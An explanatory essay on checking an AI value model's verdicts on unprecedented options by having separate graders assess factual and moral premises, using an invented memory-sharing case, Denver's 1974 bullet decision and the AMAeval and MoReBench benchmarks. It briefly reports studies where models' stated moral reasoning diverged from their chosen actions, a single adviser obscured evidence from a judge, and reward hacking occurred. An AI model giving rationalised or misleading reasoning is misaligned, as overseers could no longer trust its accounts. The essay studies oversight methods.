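# Judging unprecedented options by splitting the verdict into premises people can check

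## How a verdict on an unfamiliar option is split into premises

A *value model* is an AI system, or part of one, that developers train to predict how good or acceptable people would find an option. People compare two answers, plans or outcomes, and the model learns to predict which they would prefer. Its *verdict* is its overall judgment that an option is good, bad, permissible or better than another. For familiar options, anyone can test the model's verdicts by asking people and counting how often it predicted correctly. People can't run this test on an *unprecedented option*, a possible action or state of affairs that no one has experienced or judged, and that resembles no judged case closely enough to settle its value. One proposal for such cases is to have the model give its verdict as an argument made up of predictions about what would happen and moral claims that people already know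 how to assess. Under this proposal, people grade each premise separately.

Someone could still describe the option to a thousand people and ask for their *holistic judgments*, verdicts formed by considering the whole option at once rather than by grading its parts separately. But they would be guessing too. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), a paper calling for experiments on how people answer questions about their values, lists reasons to distrust direct answers even on more ordinary matters, including bias, lack of expertise and a limited ability to think hard questions through. When a model and a crowd disagree about something nobody has lived with, the disagreement alone doesn't show which is wrong.

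A good record on familiar cases doesn't settle it either, because one set of past choices can fit several accounts of what people care about. In *Deep Value Benchmark*, Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) showed language models 5, 20 or 40 choices by one user in which a moral value and a superficial feature always went together. For example, the user might always prefer an assistant that avoids harm and writes formally to one that puts justice first and writes informally. The test question then swapped the styles, so that the harm-avoiding assistant wrote informally. Across nine models, the prediction followed the value in only 30 percent of trials, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Telling the models to attend to the underlying value helped somewhat but still left them below chance. A purpose-built value model would be trained on much more than a few dozen examples in a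 prompt, so the figure may not apply to it. The same ambiguity would remain, because both accounts of the user fit every past choice but predict different choices in the new case.

A bare verdict is also hard to check. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) base their approach on the assumption that evaluating an outcome is usually easier than producing it. They concede that this can fail for yes-or-no questions. "Is this permissible?" is such a question, and a person who can tell that "yes" is correct hardly needed the model to answer it. They argue that the assumption holds again when the user also wants an explanation, since an explanation is typically easier to evaluate than to produce.

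The idea of checking an answer through its parts comes from three 2018 proposals for supervising AI on tasks too hard for people to judge directly. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) described iterated amplification, in which a person splits a hard question into subquestions, copies of a model answer them, and the person combines the answers. Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling, in which models trained on narrower tasks help people evaluate the work of the next, more capable model.

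The early experiments did not test moral questions. Christiano and colleagues tried amplification on five toy tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, and used a hand-written algorithm in place of the person who does the splitting. They say that these experiments do not show whether humans can split up interesting real tasks. Eight years later, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) still lists "fuzzy" tasks, which have no automatic way to score an answer, as future work.

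### The steps

Applied to a verdict about value, the scheme runs as follows.

1. The model states its verdict on the option.
2. It lists its premises. A *factual premise* is a claim about what the option is or what would follow from it, true or false whatever one values. A *moral premise* is a claim about what matters or what is right, stated so that people can assess it from cases they already know.
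3. It states a *combination rule*, the rule that turns the graded premises into a verdict.
4. *Graders* assess the premises and the rule. A grader is a person, or a model standing in for one, who assesses a single premise or step. Each grader sees one item, without the verdict and without the other items.
5. Someone applies the rule to the grades and compares the result with the verdict the model gave. If the two differ, the argument does not support the verdict.

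Keeping graders apart is meant to guard against belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. Irving and colleagues count this bias among the main worries for debate. A grader who finds an option repellent and knows that a premise supports it may mark that premise false even when it is true.

Different rules for combining premises can give different verdicts from the same grades. Under logical deduction, the verdict follows only if every premise is true, so graders who are 95 percent sure of each of six premises, with independent errors, should be only about 74 percent sure that all six hold. A weighted sum lets a strong consideration make up for a weak one. A weakest-step test gives the whole argument the grade of its worst step. Choosing among these rules is partly a moral matter. Christiano and colleagues illustrate amplification with a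 comparison of two designs for a city's transit system, in which copies of a model separately compare usefulness and cost and search for risks. Somebody must then decide which risks the city should accept. Christiano and colleagues note that combining the answers usually takes "both facts and value judgments".

Graders should read the premises as an argument for the verdict, without assuming that the model used them to reach it. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 600 responses from 13 language models to six classic moral dilemmas. For most of the models, the stated reasoning broadly matched the chosen action, but a subset gave arguments based on abstract universal principles while choosing actions that fit a more conventional, rule-following outlook. Language models scored the responses, so the exact size of the mismatch is uncertain. Such a mismatch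 means the premises can't be relied on to show how the model reached its verdict. It matters much less when graders are checking whether the premises are true and support the verdict, just as a proof can be sound however its author found it.

### Two people who share all their memories

In an invented example, a procedure lets two consenting adults permanently share all their memories. From the day of the operation, each can recall whatever the other can, old or new, as if first-hand. A clinic asks a value model whether it may offer the procedure to any two adults who both request it. The model outputs a verdict that the clinic may, along with six premises for that verdict.

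| Premise | Who could grade it | On what evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness (factual): most couples would report greater closeness a year later | Psychologists who study couples | Surveys of couples after large disclosures; later, the first volunteers |
| Permanence (factual): nobody can undo the change | Neurologists and the engineers of the procedure | How the procedure works; attempts to reverse it in animals |
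| Understanding (factual): after three months of counselling, four in five applicants can say correctly what the procedure would do to them | Clinicians who assess patients' capacity to consent | A test that applicants take before any operation |
| Benefit (moral): greater closeness is good for partners who want it | Members of the public | Marriages and friendships they know |
| Consent (moral): irreversible choices need stronger consent than reversible ones | Members of the public, medical ethicists | Sterilisation compared with a haircut; kidney donation by the living |
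| Liberty (moral): adults may take risks with their own lives that others would refuse | Members of the public | Mountaineering, boxing |

The combination rule is a weighted sum with three entries. Closeness adds 4 if graders accept the closeness and benefit premises. The couple's freedom to choose adds 3 if graders accept the liberty premise. The consent problem, that the change is permanent and one applicant in five doesn't understand this, subtracts 5 if graders accept the premises on permanence, understanding and consent. The procedure is permissible if the total is above zero. With all six premises accepted, the total is 4 + 3 − 5 = 2, so the procedure is permissible. If the psychologists reject the closeness premise, the first entry drops out and the total becomes −2, which overturns the verdict. The scheme's main appeal is that a specialist who knows about couples can overturn the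 verdict without having any opinion about sharing memories.

The wording of a premise affects whether it can be checked as a purely factual claim. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* warns that values are entangled with facts about the world and that people who build models cannot cleanly separate the two. "Most couples would report greater closeness" is a claim about answers to a questionnaire. If the premise were "Most couples would be closer", the grader would have to decide what counts as real closeness between two people who can no longer keep anything from each other, which is not a purely factual question.

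Splitting the verdict moves the unfamiliarity into premises for which people have some idea how to find evidence, though the evidence is better for some premises than for others. The clinic can test the understanding premise as soon as a first group of applicants has finished the three months of counselling, before anyone undergoes the procedure. The closeness premise remains a forecast about something nobody has done. Surveys of couples who confessed an affair or read each other's diaries are only distantly relevant to it, so an honest grader would give it a wide margin of error. People can assess the moral premises from known cases, but a principle that holds for kidney donation might need amending for a shared mind.

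Using models as graders would save money, but the evidence for doing so is weakest on the moral premises. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, 2025) compared language models with people on 1,618 real-life dilemmas and found that the models reproduced human judgments only where people largely agreed. People disagree about claims like the liberty premise. Rewarding a model for arguing well about morality doesn't look like a remedy. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), a language model judged the quality of moral arguments in pairs and trained on its own rankings. Afterwards it changed its answer about half as often when a question was presented differently, but it accepted the framing of questions more readily and its accuracy on held-out moral judgments fell. A grader therefore has to check whether a premise is true, rather than whether it is well argued.

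### Correct grades and a wrong verdict

Suppose that the graders get everything right: all six premises are true. The verdict can still be wrong in at least three ways.

An *omitted consideration* is something that bears on the verdict but that the model left out of its stated premises. Here, the partners' memories include other people's secrets. One partner's sister once told him about an abortion, and the other partner is a doctor who remembers her patients' diagnoses. None of these people agreed to the operation, which would reveal their secrets to someone they may never have met. No premise mentions them, so graders have no reason to raise the point. Leike and colleagues wrote of their own scheme that the split of an evaluation "needs to be exhaustive", since a trained system may push any neglected aspect in an arbitrary direction. Moral premises may be especially likely to be left out.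 Russo sorted the reasons people and models gave into 60 values and found that the models drew on a narrower set than people did.

The party defending the verdict also writes the list, which makes matters worse. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews experiments on consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer before a judge. Judges were less accurate when experimenters assigned this adviser the wrong answer half the time than when two advisers debated. With human advisers, many of the errors arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. An honest value model can have the same effect. Leike and colleagues suggest having a second model criticise the proposed split by naming what it omits. This would probably work for the secrets, because a critic only has to notice that the procedure transfers *all* memories and ask who else is in them.

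An *emergent consideration* is an omitted consideration that is harder to find because it arises only from the option's features in combination. Suppose that five years after the operation, a surgeon asks one of the two partners to agree to a risky treatment. The patient's answer must be her own, but she now remembers first-hand both her own dread of hospitals and her partner's trust in them, so it is unclear whether either of them can still consent separately. This doubt arises only when the sharing is complete, mutual, first-hand and permanent all at once. People can tell each other a great deal and still decide alone, a tattoo is permanent but doesn't change its owner's will, and someone could read all of another person's diaries and still know whose wishes were whose. A critic who checked the features one at a time would therefore find no problem with any of them. The consent premise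 in the table doesn't cover the doubt either, since it concerns consent before the operation.

The main question can get lost when other kinds of work are split, too. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes an experiment in which delegating subtasks helped on factual and reading-comprehension questions but failed completely at detecting deception. The subtasks covered what a conversation was about but left out whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously.

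Finally, the combination rule can be wrong. Four in five applicants understand the procedure, but if one partner's understanding were independent of the other's, both would understand it in only 64 percent of couples (0.8 × 0.8). The verdict therefore allows the clinic to operate on many couples in which at least one partner doesn't understand the permanent change. The weighted sum permits this because the +4 for closeness helps offset the −5 for consent. Most people who accept the consent premise would mean that the clinic must refuse if either partner fails the test, however much closer the two would feel. Under that rule, the same six grades support a narrower verdict, that the clinic may offer the procedure to couples in which both partners pass.

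A grader who saw the original rule by itself might well have approved it, because adding up benefits and drawbacks is a reasonable way to choose a bus route. Irving and colleagues observe that zooming in on a single consideration works perfectly when considerations combine by a simple operation like addition, but that it is unclear whether it gives the right outcome in general. Addition goes wrong when features *interact*, meaning that the value of one depends on which others are present. Here, the value of closeness depends on consent. To notice this, a grader has to see the rule next to the premises it combines, but a grader who sees both can work out the verdict, which reintroduces belief bias.

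## The Denver police bullet: experts grade the facts, citizens weigh the values

In 1974 the chief of the Denver Police Department recommended that his officers switch to hollow-point handgun bullets, which have a cavity in the nose. The department complained that its standard round-nosed bullet had too little "stopping effectiveness", so a person an officer had shot might still fire back. Supporters claimed that hollow-points flatten on impact, which makes them more likely to stop an attacker and less likely to pass through him or ricochet. The American Civil Liberties Union, minority groups and others objected that hollow-points caused far worse wounds and were really outlawed "dum-dum" bullets. The proposed *Ordinance to Prohibit the use of hollow-pointed ammunition by Denver Police* (1974) would have banned them. The city held public hearings, and both sides turned to ballistics experts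 for support.

Kenneth Hammond, a psychologist at the University of Colorado, and Leonard Adelman intervened in this dispute by giving questions of fact and questions of value to different people. They described the work in *Science, Values, and Human Judgment* (1976). The psychologist Robyn Dawes retold it, with long quotations, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), where he used it to argue that simple sums often beat expert intuition. Denver is a real case of separate grading on a decision that people cared about, though it did not involve AI.

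### The procedure

Hammond and Adelman thought that everyone was arguing about the wrong thing. "Use the hollow-point" combines a claim about what the bullet does with a view about what a police bullet ought to do. By arguing for one bullet or another, both groups were making judgments outside their expertise, the policymakers about ballistics and the ballistics experts about policy. The researchers broke the question down in four steps.

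1. They found out from the policymakers what mattered about a bullet. Three dimensions came out of this: stopping effectiveness (the probability that someone hit in the torso could not return fire), the probability of serious injury, and the probability of harm to bystanders.
2. Ballistics experts rated actual bullets on each dimension. They did not have to say how much any dimension mattered.
3. Officials and citizens judged hypothetical bullets, which the researchers described only by their scores on the three dimensions. The researchers then worked out which weights would best reproduce each person's judgments, so nobody had to name a weight outright.
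4. The researchers multiplied each expert rating by its weight and added up the results.

The last step is a combination rule of the weighted-sum kind. If *r* is a bullet's rating on a dimension and *w* is the weight of that dimension, then

value of a bullet = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + *w*₃*r*₃

with the ratings arranged so that a higher number is always better.

The policymakers could not agree on the weights, so Hammond and Adelman suggested equal ones. The bullet with the highest total score was better at stopping an attacker than the department's standard round, and less likely to cause serious injury or threaten bystanders. It was also less likely to cause injury than the hollow-point the department had recommended. Hammond and Adelman reported that the City Council and all the other parties accepted the bullet, and that the police were using it by the time their paper came out.

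According to Dawes, the experts' ratings showed that injury and danger to bystanders depended mostly on how deeply a bullet penetrates, while stopping effectiveness depended mostly on the width of the entry wound. This outcome was possible because a bullet could therefore improve on the old one in both respects. The two sides had argued as if a bullet that stopped people better must also hurt them more.

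An invented example with scores out of 100 shows what the weights do.

| Bullet | Stopping | Mildness of wounds | Bystander safety | Total with equal weights | Total with half the weight on stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old round-nose | 40 | 50 | 50 | 46.7 | 45.0 |
| Hollow-point | 90 | 40 | 40 | 56.7 | 65.0 |
| Compromise | 60 | 65 | 65 | 63.3 | 62.5 |

The compromise bullet scores highest when the three criteria have equal weight. If stopping gets half the weight and the other two get a quarter each, the hollow-point scores highest, even though the experts' ratings haven't changed. But the compromise bullet is rated better than the old round-nose on all three criteria, so it scores higher than the round-nose under any positive weights.

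Likewise, anyone who cared about any of the three dimensions had a reason to prefer the bullet Denver adopted to the one it replaced, however they weighted the dimensions. The experts' ratings could also rule out all but eight candidates without any value judgment beyond the choice of dimensions. Dawes mentions in a footnote that only eight bullets were on the *Pareto frontier*. For every other bullet, some alternative was at least as good on both stopping and harm and better on one of them. Choosing among the eight did require weights.

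Equal weights don't settle that neutrally, because the experts' scores for injury and for bystander harm rose and fell almost together, so two thirds of the total went to what was nearly a single measurement. A police officer could complain that this counts penetration twice and that stopping should get half the total weight, as in the last column of the table. An opponent could answer that the suspect and the bystander are different people and that each deserves a separate weight. Ballistics can't settle this disagreement. Dawes also warns that equal weighting in general makes sense only after unlike quantities have been standardised, which means rescaling each by how much it varies. The trade-off then depends on which options are on the list. If all the candidates wound people about equally badly, a tiny difference in wounding will count as much as a large difference in stopping.

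It's also hard to know how much of the agreement came from the method. Denver is one case, and the people who reported its success were the people who ran it. In New York City in 1998, a committee of non-experts watched firearms specialists shoot into gelatin, examined the bullets with them, and reached unanimous conclusions without Denver's division of labour. But that was a single committee, while Denver had opposing camps. Los Angeles also had opposing camps, but they reached no settlement. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Affirms Its Approval of Hollow-Point Bullet Use* recounts that the Police Commission there went ahead with a trial of hollow-points despite pleas from community and civil rights organisations.

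### Hammond's case for keeping facts and values apart

Hammond and Adelman complained that in disputes like this one, people form their judgments privately and then defend them publicly "with enthusiasm and tenacity". Hammond and his colleagues later argued in *Making Better use of Scientific Knowledge* (1992) that failing to separate fact from value, or truth from justice, leads to "wasted knowledge and unnecessary dispute".

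Denver had examples of both wasted knowledge and unnecessary dispute. When an expert tells a council to buy the hollow-point, the council can't tell how much of the advice is ballistics and how much is the expert's own view of policing. If another expert says the opposite, their knowledge is wasted, because the council learns nothing from either of them even though they may agree completely about how the bullets behave. The unnecessary dispute arises because a mixed verdict hides what people disagree about. Two citizens on opposite sides might want the same things from a bullet and differ only about which one penetrates further, which a test could settle. Or they might agree about the bullets and differ about how much a suspect's injuries should count, in which case no test will help and they would do better to discuss that question.

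Dawes also argued that experts are much better at picking out and coding the relevant information than at combining it. He cited a study in which doctors coded biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then gave each an overall rating of severity. Those ratings did not predict how long the patients survived, but a statistical model based on the features the same doctors had coded did. At his own university, the admissions committee's ratings of graduate applicants correlated only 0.19 with the faculty's later ratings of those students, though that figure came from only 23 students. An equally weighted sum of test scores, grades and the selectivity of the student's college correlated 0.48 with the faculty's ratings.

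The biopsy and admissions studies compared sums of separately graded considerations with holistic judgments by scoring both against an outcome, either how many months patients survived or what ratings students earned. No later measurement can show which bullet was best for Denver, because "best" depends on the weights. So these studies don't establish that a sum is more trustworthy than a holistic judgment about values. Dawes would use a sum even when the outcome can't be measured, provided people know which considerations matter and in which direction. That may be sensible, but the stronger reason for using a sum in Denver is that everyone could see what went into it and object to a particular number.

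### Whether accepting a fact takes a value judgment

The division of labour assumes that experts can supply facts without making value judgments. The philosopher Richard Rudner had denied this two decades earlier, in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). He argued that evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must have decided that the evidence is strong enough, and that this decision depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. In Rudner's example, we should demand far more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is not defective, because a mistake about the drug could kill people.

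Elementary decision theory puts this into a formula. Let *p* be the probability that a claim is true, *A* the harm of accepting it if it is false, and *R* the harm of rejecting it if it is true. Accepting the claim has the lower expected harm when (1 − *p*)*A* is less than *pR*, which is the same as

*p* > *A* / (*A* + *R*)

If wrongly passing the drug is 999 times as bad as wrongly withholding it, the scientist should be more than 99.9 percent sure that it is safe before accepting that it is. If the two mistakes about the buckles are equally bad, being more than 50 percent sure is enough. The values of *A* and *R* are judgments about how bad each mistake would be, not facts about drugs or buckles.

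Suppose a Denver ballistics expert has to mark "this bullet is less dangerous to bystanders" as true or false, and is 70 percent sure it is true. By ticking "true", the expert decides on the bystanders' behalf that a 30 percent chance of error is acceptable, which is the kind of decision citizens were supposed to make.

The natural reply is that the expert shouldn't tick anything. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey gave the best-known version of this reply in 1956, arguing that a scientist's job is to assign probabilities to hypotheses, not to accept or reject them. If the expert reports a probability of 70 percent, a city that mainly fears ricochets and a city that worries more about its officers can both use that figure and act differently on it.

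This can work well in the memory-sharing clinic case, where the sum was 4 for closeness, plus 3 for liberty, minus 5 for the consent problem. Suppose the psychologists report a probability *p* that the closeness premise is true, instead of accepting or rejecting it, and the rule adds 4*p*. With the other premises accepted, the total is 4*p* + 3 − 5, which is above zero whenever *p* is above 0.5. If the public raises the consent problem's weight to 6, *p* has to be above 0.75. The public's weights set the threshold for *p*, but they don't change the probability that the psychologists report.

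Rudner anticipated this objection. He answered that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.7 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.7, and that accepting it takes a value judgment, as accepting any hypothesis does. Stated this simply, the argument seems too quick, because having a degree of confidence is not obviously the same as accepting a claim about it. An expert who hesitates between 0.6 and 0.7 can also report the range, and the difference would change the clinic's total by only 0.4. But Rudner was right that the expert has to arrive at the number somehow, and values can influence it in the process.

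In *An Evaluation of Police Handgun Ammunition*, a federal study of the same choice of ammunition, Dobbyn, Bruchey and Shubin (1975) set out to give police departments facts in place of opinion and emotion. They asked a team of medical experts to imagine an armed attacker who believes that only continued aggression will save his life, and to judge which parts of his body, if wounded, would instantly leave him unable to use his weapon. They combined these judgments with a computer model of the human body made of blocks 5 by 5 by 25 millimetres, estimates of where officers' shots would land, and the size of the temporary cavity that each type of bullet opens in soft tissue. The result was an index of how well each bullet incapacitates.

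Their instructions to the medical experts ruled out pain as a contributing factor. They call the criterion stringent, and it suits an officer who would be in danger if pain failed to stop an attacker. But if pain does stop some attackers, the index understates how well less damaging bullets work. Someone more worried about needless wounds might have counted pain. The index therefore already contained a judgment about which mistake is worse, and a city council reading a table of results wouldn't see it.

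The scheme can still work, but it needs a longer list of premises. The list should include "Pain does not count towards stopping an attacker," so that citizens can reject it. Rudner proposed much the same remedy when he wrote that scientific objectivity lies partly in being precise about which value judgments are made in an inquiry. In a later book on social policy, Hammond held that uncertainty makes error inevitable and injustice for some people unavoidable. If so, somebody has to choose which errors to risk, and it's better if the ballistics laboratory doesn't make that choice without telling anyone.

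Separating facts from values also doesn't protect against experts who are mistaken. In Shooting Times' *Revising The Standards For Police Ammo Gelatin Tests*, a former examiner at the Dallas crime laboratory recalls that in 1974 the lab recommended the right bullet "for the wrong reason", because it relied largely on the volume of the temporary cavity in gelatin. In *Handgun Wounding Factors and Effectiveness*, Patrick (1989), an FBI firearms instructor, still complained of a "dearth of credible research" on stopping power. Denver's citizens could weigh stopping effectiveness carefully and still depend on ratings that nobody could make very well.

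### Words that describe and judge at once

The wording of a factual premise can also contain a value judgment. Philosophers call words such as "cruel" *thick concepts* because they describe roughly what happened and evaluate it at once. Dupré gives the example "Sam is a violent little boy" in *Fact and Value*. A psychologist might mean only that Sam commits more than five acts of aggression an hour, but Sam's parents will hear a criticism of him, and probably of themselves.

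"Hollow-points are cruel" is plainly a value judgment, but "hollow-points cause more serious injury", which is close to one of Denver's three dimensions, also contains one. A surgeon grading it must decide whether losing a finger is more serious than spending a month in bed. Causing serious injury can also count in a bullet's favour. In the scenario that Dobbyn and colleagues gave their medical experts, an officer must inflict a "swift, incapacitating injury" to save his own life. The researchers recommended that governments choose ammunition by its power to incapacitate, explicitly not its lethality, and by the safety of the general public. Their recommendation doesn't include harm to the person shot, which carried a third of the weight in Denver. Even if experts graded every bullet perfectly on both sets of criteria, the two sets could favour different bullets.

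Calling the bullet a "dum-dum" likewise described it as expanding and condemned it by association with a ban. *Examining the Hollowpoint, Part 1* (1975), a short discussion of the legal and moral questions, acknowledged that the Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907 banned expanding bullets. Dobbyn and colleagues relay the counter-argument that those rules allow only fully jacketed bullets, so the traditional police round would break them too. If that is right, the objection applies to both the old bullet and the new one, and gives no reason to prefer either.

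Denver defined stopping effectiveness by whether a person hit in the torso could return fire. Dupré accepts that definitions make loaded terms more precise but doubts that they remove the evaluation. A score on a violence index is of no use to anyone who doesn't know whether it is high or low, good or bad. People adopt the technical term because they hope it will serve the same purpose as the loaded word.

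Grading facts and values separately is risky when experts and citizens mean different things by the same term. Suppose experts score "serious injury" by the depth of the wound in gelatin, while citizens, who never see that definition, weigh it in the ordinary sense, with lifelong disability in mind. Even if the experts' ratings are accurate and the citizens' weights sincere, multiplying them gives a number with no clear meaning. A single person judging the whole bullet would be less likely to make this mistake, because they would use the same idea of injury throughout. The argument needs an extra moral premise that the measured quantity is a good enough stand-in for what people care about, and someone has to grade that premise too.

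Dupré concludes that a sharp line between fact and value is untenable, and that assuming one is often harmful. Mazur, Marino and Becker (1981), in *Separating Disputes over Facts from Disputes over Values*, think that policy disputes don't need a sharp line and that removing the blatant value statements is enough. Values that all sides share, or that are too subtle to affect the decision, can harmlessly stay in the factual claims. This seems right for most of the Denver dispute, since both sides wanted fewer injured bystanders.

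Mazur tried it on a more bitter dispute, over whether high-voltage transmission lines endanger people's health. As referee, he asked experts on both sides to help list the disputed facts. Marino and Becker, who opposed the lines, sent three claims: that the fields around the lines can cause biological effects in people, that they are likely to, and that no likely effect "can be shown to be nonhazardous". Experts on the other side protested that these were untestable, because refuting them would require proving that no effect of any kind exists. The revised claims were that people exposed for as little as five years would differ from an unexposed group in growth, biological stress, nervous and cardiovascular functioning, and behaviour, and the list included ways to measure each. Two of the four experts on the other side now found the claims specific enough to disagree with, but a third still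 thought them almost impossible to judge.

The exchange cleared up a misunderstanding: Marino and Becker had attributed a view to one opponent that he told Mazur he didn't hold. Separating the facts from the values had gone fairly well, but the experts who defended the lines then refused to debate the list. Some feared that a public debate would make their critics look more credible.

A value model that writes its own factual premises could make them as hard to refute as those in Marino and Becker's first list. Mazur, Marino and Becker quote a scientist's claim that supersonic aircraft would reduce ozone by "up to 20 percent", which any reduction above zero would confirm. A grader would have to mark such a premise true. Someone should therefore check what result would make a factual premise false before anyone grades it.

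### Why Denver was an easy case

The Denver decision had only three dimensions, and policymakers could name them before the experts rated anything because police shootings had a long history. Everybody knew roughly what bullets do to attackers and bystanders, and people who thought the suspect's injuries mattered were at the hearings to insist on it. The options were also familiar. Each was a bullet much like the one officers already used, so experts could test it and citizens could weigh its effects without having to imagine a new kind of harm.

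The weighted sum also had favourable conditions. Nobody was designing bullets to score well on it, a practice that can make a sum unreliable even if it works on ordinary candidates. Sparing bystanders also makes a bullet better however well it stops attackers, so adding the scores left out little interaction between the two criteria. Dawes explicitly states a similar condition for prediction, which is that sums work well when a higher score on each variable goes with a better outcome, whatever the other scores are.

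Officials asked to name the dimensions for the memory-sharing clinic would have no earlier operations to learn from. They might well list closeness, consent and liberty, as the model did, and leave out the sister's secret and the question of who can consent afterwards.

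## AMAeval: grading a language model's moral reasoning step by step

In *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025) had people grade a language model's moral arguments one step at a time, which nobody did in Denver, where experts rated bullets and citizens supplied the weights. The graded arguments became AMAeval, a benchmark, or fixed set of test items for comparing models. "AMA" stands for artificial moral assistant, a system that would help people think through a moral choice without making it for them. Philosophers had proposed such assistants but had not specified how one should reason, so Galatolo and colleagues began by setting out the steps.

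### A doctor and a patient who wants to die

The method starts from a description of a hard choice and a list of abstract values. The benchmark uses five values from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account of what people care about morally: authority, care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity. In one item, a doctor called Lucas learns that a terminally ill patient wants assisted suicide. The reasoning goes as follows.

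1. List the actions Lucas could take. One is to help the patient die.
2. Predict what would follow from each action. If Lucas helps, the patient's life ends.
3. Derive a *precept*, a specific rule for the situation, from one of the values. The argument from sanctity is that life is inherently valuable, so Lucas should uphold the sanctity of life.
4. Test the predicted consequences against the precept. By helping the patient die, the argument goes, Lucas fails to uphold the sanctity of life, so the action contradicts the precept.

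In step 4, the model gives a 1 if the consequences satisfy the precept and a 0 if they contradict it. It then repeats steps 3 and 4 for the other values. The predictions are factual premises, and the precepts are moral premises. Galatolo and colleagues have the model derive the precepts, instead of supplying rules such as "do not lie", because they accept the particularist view that no such rule holds in every situation.

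In Lucas's case the precept is hardly more specific than the value. It leaves open whether upholding the sanctity of life means never helping to end a life, or can include honouring a dying person's wishes about how to die. A grader could accept the derivation because it commits them to so little. The real disagreement would then come up in step 4, which was supposed to be simple deduction.

### How far the annotators agreed

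Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote 200 derivations of precepts (40 scenarios with five values each) and 1,090 arguments applying precepts to actions. The annotators came from a pool of eight people, all graduate students or more senior. They scored each derivation from 1 (unconvincing) to 4 (convincing), or marked the value as irrelevant to the scenario. They marked each application as correct or incorrect.

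In another scenario, Clara discovers that her father has been cheating elderly people. A derivation from fairness concluded that one should hold people to account for exploiting others, and it scored 4. A derivation from loyalty concluded that loyalty should not come at the expense of justice, and it scored 1. The second conclusion may be good advice, but it limits loyalty and hardly follows from it.

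The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares how much annotators disagree with how much they would disagree by chance:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 if annotators always agree and 0 if they agree no more than chance would predict. If two people disagree on 15 percent of yes-or-no items and would disagree on 50 percent by chance, alpha is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70. For scores on a scale, some versions of alpha treat scores of 1 and 4 as a bigger disagreement than scores of 3 and 4.

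Galatolo and colleagues report annotator agreement (alpha) of 0.68 for deriving precepts and 0.70 for applying them, on samples of more than 200 items each. A common convention treats 0.80 as reliable and about 0.67 as the lowest value that supports even tentative conclusions, so both figures are barely above the minimum. Slightly more than half of the applications were correct, so an alpha of 0.70 suggests that two annotators disagreed on roughly 15 percent of them. If two graders disagreed at that rate, independently, on each premise of a six-premise argument, they would give identical grades to all six only about 38 percent of the time (0.85⁶), so anyone using the scheme would want several graders for each premise.

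The instructions asked annotators how correct or credible the reasoning seemed intuitively, so their agreement partly reflects what people find persuasive. Vague precepts also led annotators to accept opposing arguments. For each action and precept, GPT-4o wrote one argument that the action satisfied the precept and another that it contradicted it. The instructions told annotators to avoid marking both correct where possible, but annotators marked 561 arguments correct across at most 545 pairs, so they accepted both in at least 16 pairs.

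### How the models did

Galatolo and colleagues then asked language models to grade the same arguments. On deriving precepts, the best model gave the same score as the annotators about 42 percent of the time, and on applying them, the best model matched the annotators about 71 percent of the time. Always answering "4" would have done nearly as well on the derivations, matching 35.5 percent, because annotators gave that score to 71 of the 200. Always answering "correct" would have matched about 56 percent of the usable applications, so the best model had a larger lead there, of about 14 points. Exact matching is a harsh test for a scale, though, and the most accurate model was off by 0.91 of a point on average.

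The researchers also had the models write their own arguments. To grade these, they trained classifiers, small models that learned from the annotators' grades to label reasoning as good or bad. None of the classifiers predicted the exact derivation score more than about a third of the time, so the researchers reduced those scores to a pass (3 or 4) or a fail. With that change, the classifier they chose was right on 75 percent of test items for each step.

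By this classifier's grades, Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, derived precepts well 80 percent of the time and applied them correctly 98 percent of the time. Those scores are hard to take at face value, because if the classifier wrongly failed a quarter of all good arguments, even a perfect model would score only 75 percent. A score of 98 percent means the classifier was much more lenient with this model's writing than with good arguments of that kind. The model's arguments may have been unusually clear, or may only have sounded better.

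All the models were open models from 2024 and 2025, which anyone can download. The researchers left out reasoning models, which write out a long train of thought before they answer, because they found that this text often resembled a stream of consciousness. The scores are therefore a poor guide to what models can do in late 2026.

### What newer benchmarks add

*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) did test reasoning models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek-R1, and graded them against much finer checklists. Fifty-three people trained in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas. Each criterion covers one thing that good reasoning about the dilemma should include or avoid, and has a weight from −3 to +3. (Developers also use weighted checklists like this as training rewards.) When two experts independently judged whether responses met the criteria, their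 agreement was 0.75 on Cohen's kappa, another measure that corrects for chance. That is a little higher than in AMAeval, but the experts had an easier task, because they judged whether a response mentioned or did something, not whether a moral claim was right.

The models were good at avoiding harmful advice, satisfying 72 to 86 percent of the criteria. They were much weaker at explaining how to trade off competing considerations, where scores ranged from 27 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 65 percent for the best model, a version of Qwen3.

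Chiu and colleagues also had experts write high-quality arguments for opposite conclusions about the same 30 dilemmas. The two sets scored almost the same on average, 0.53 and 0.55. The researchers wanted this result, because a checklist for a real dilemma shouldn't favour one side. But people therefore can't use a high score to decide which conclusion to accept. Someone who wants to rely on a value model's verdict needs premises that support it over the opposite verdict.

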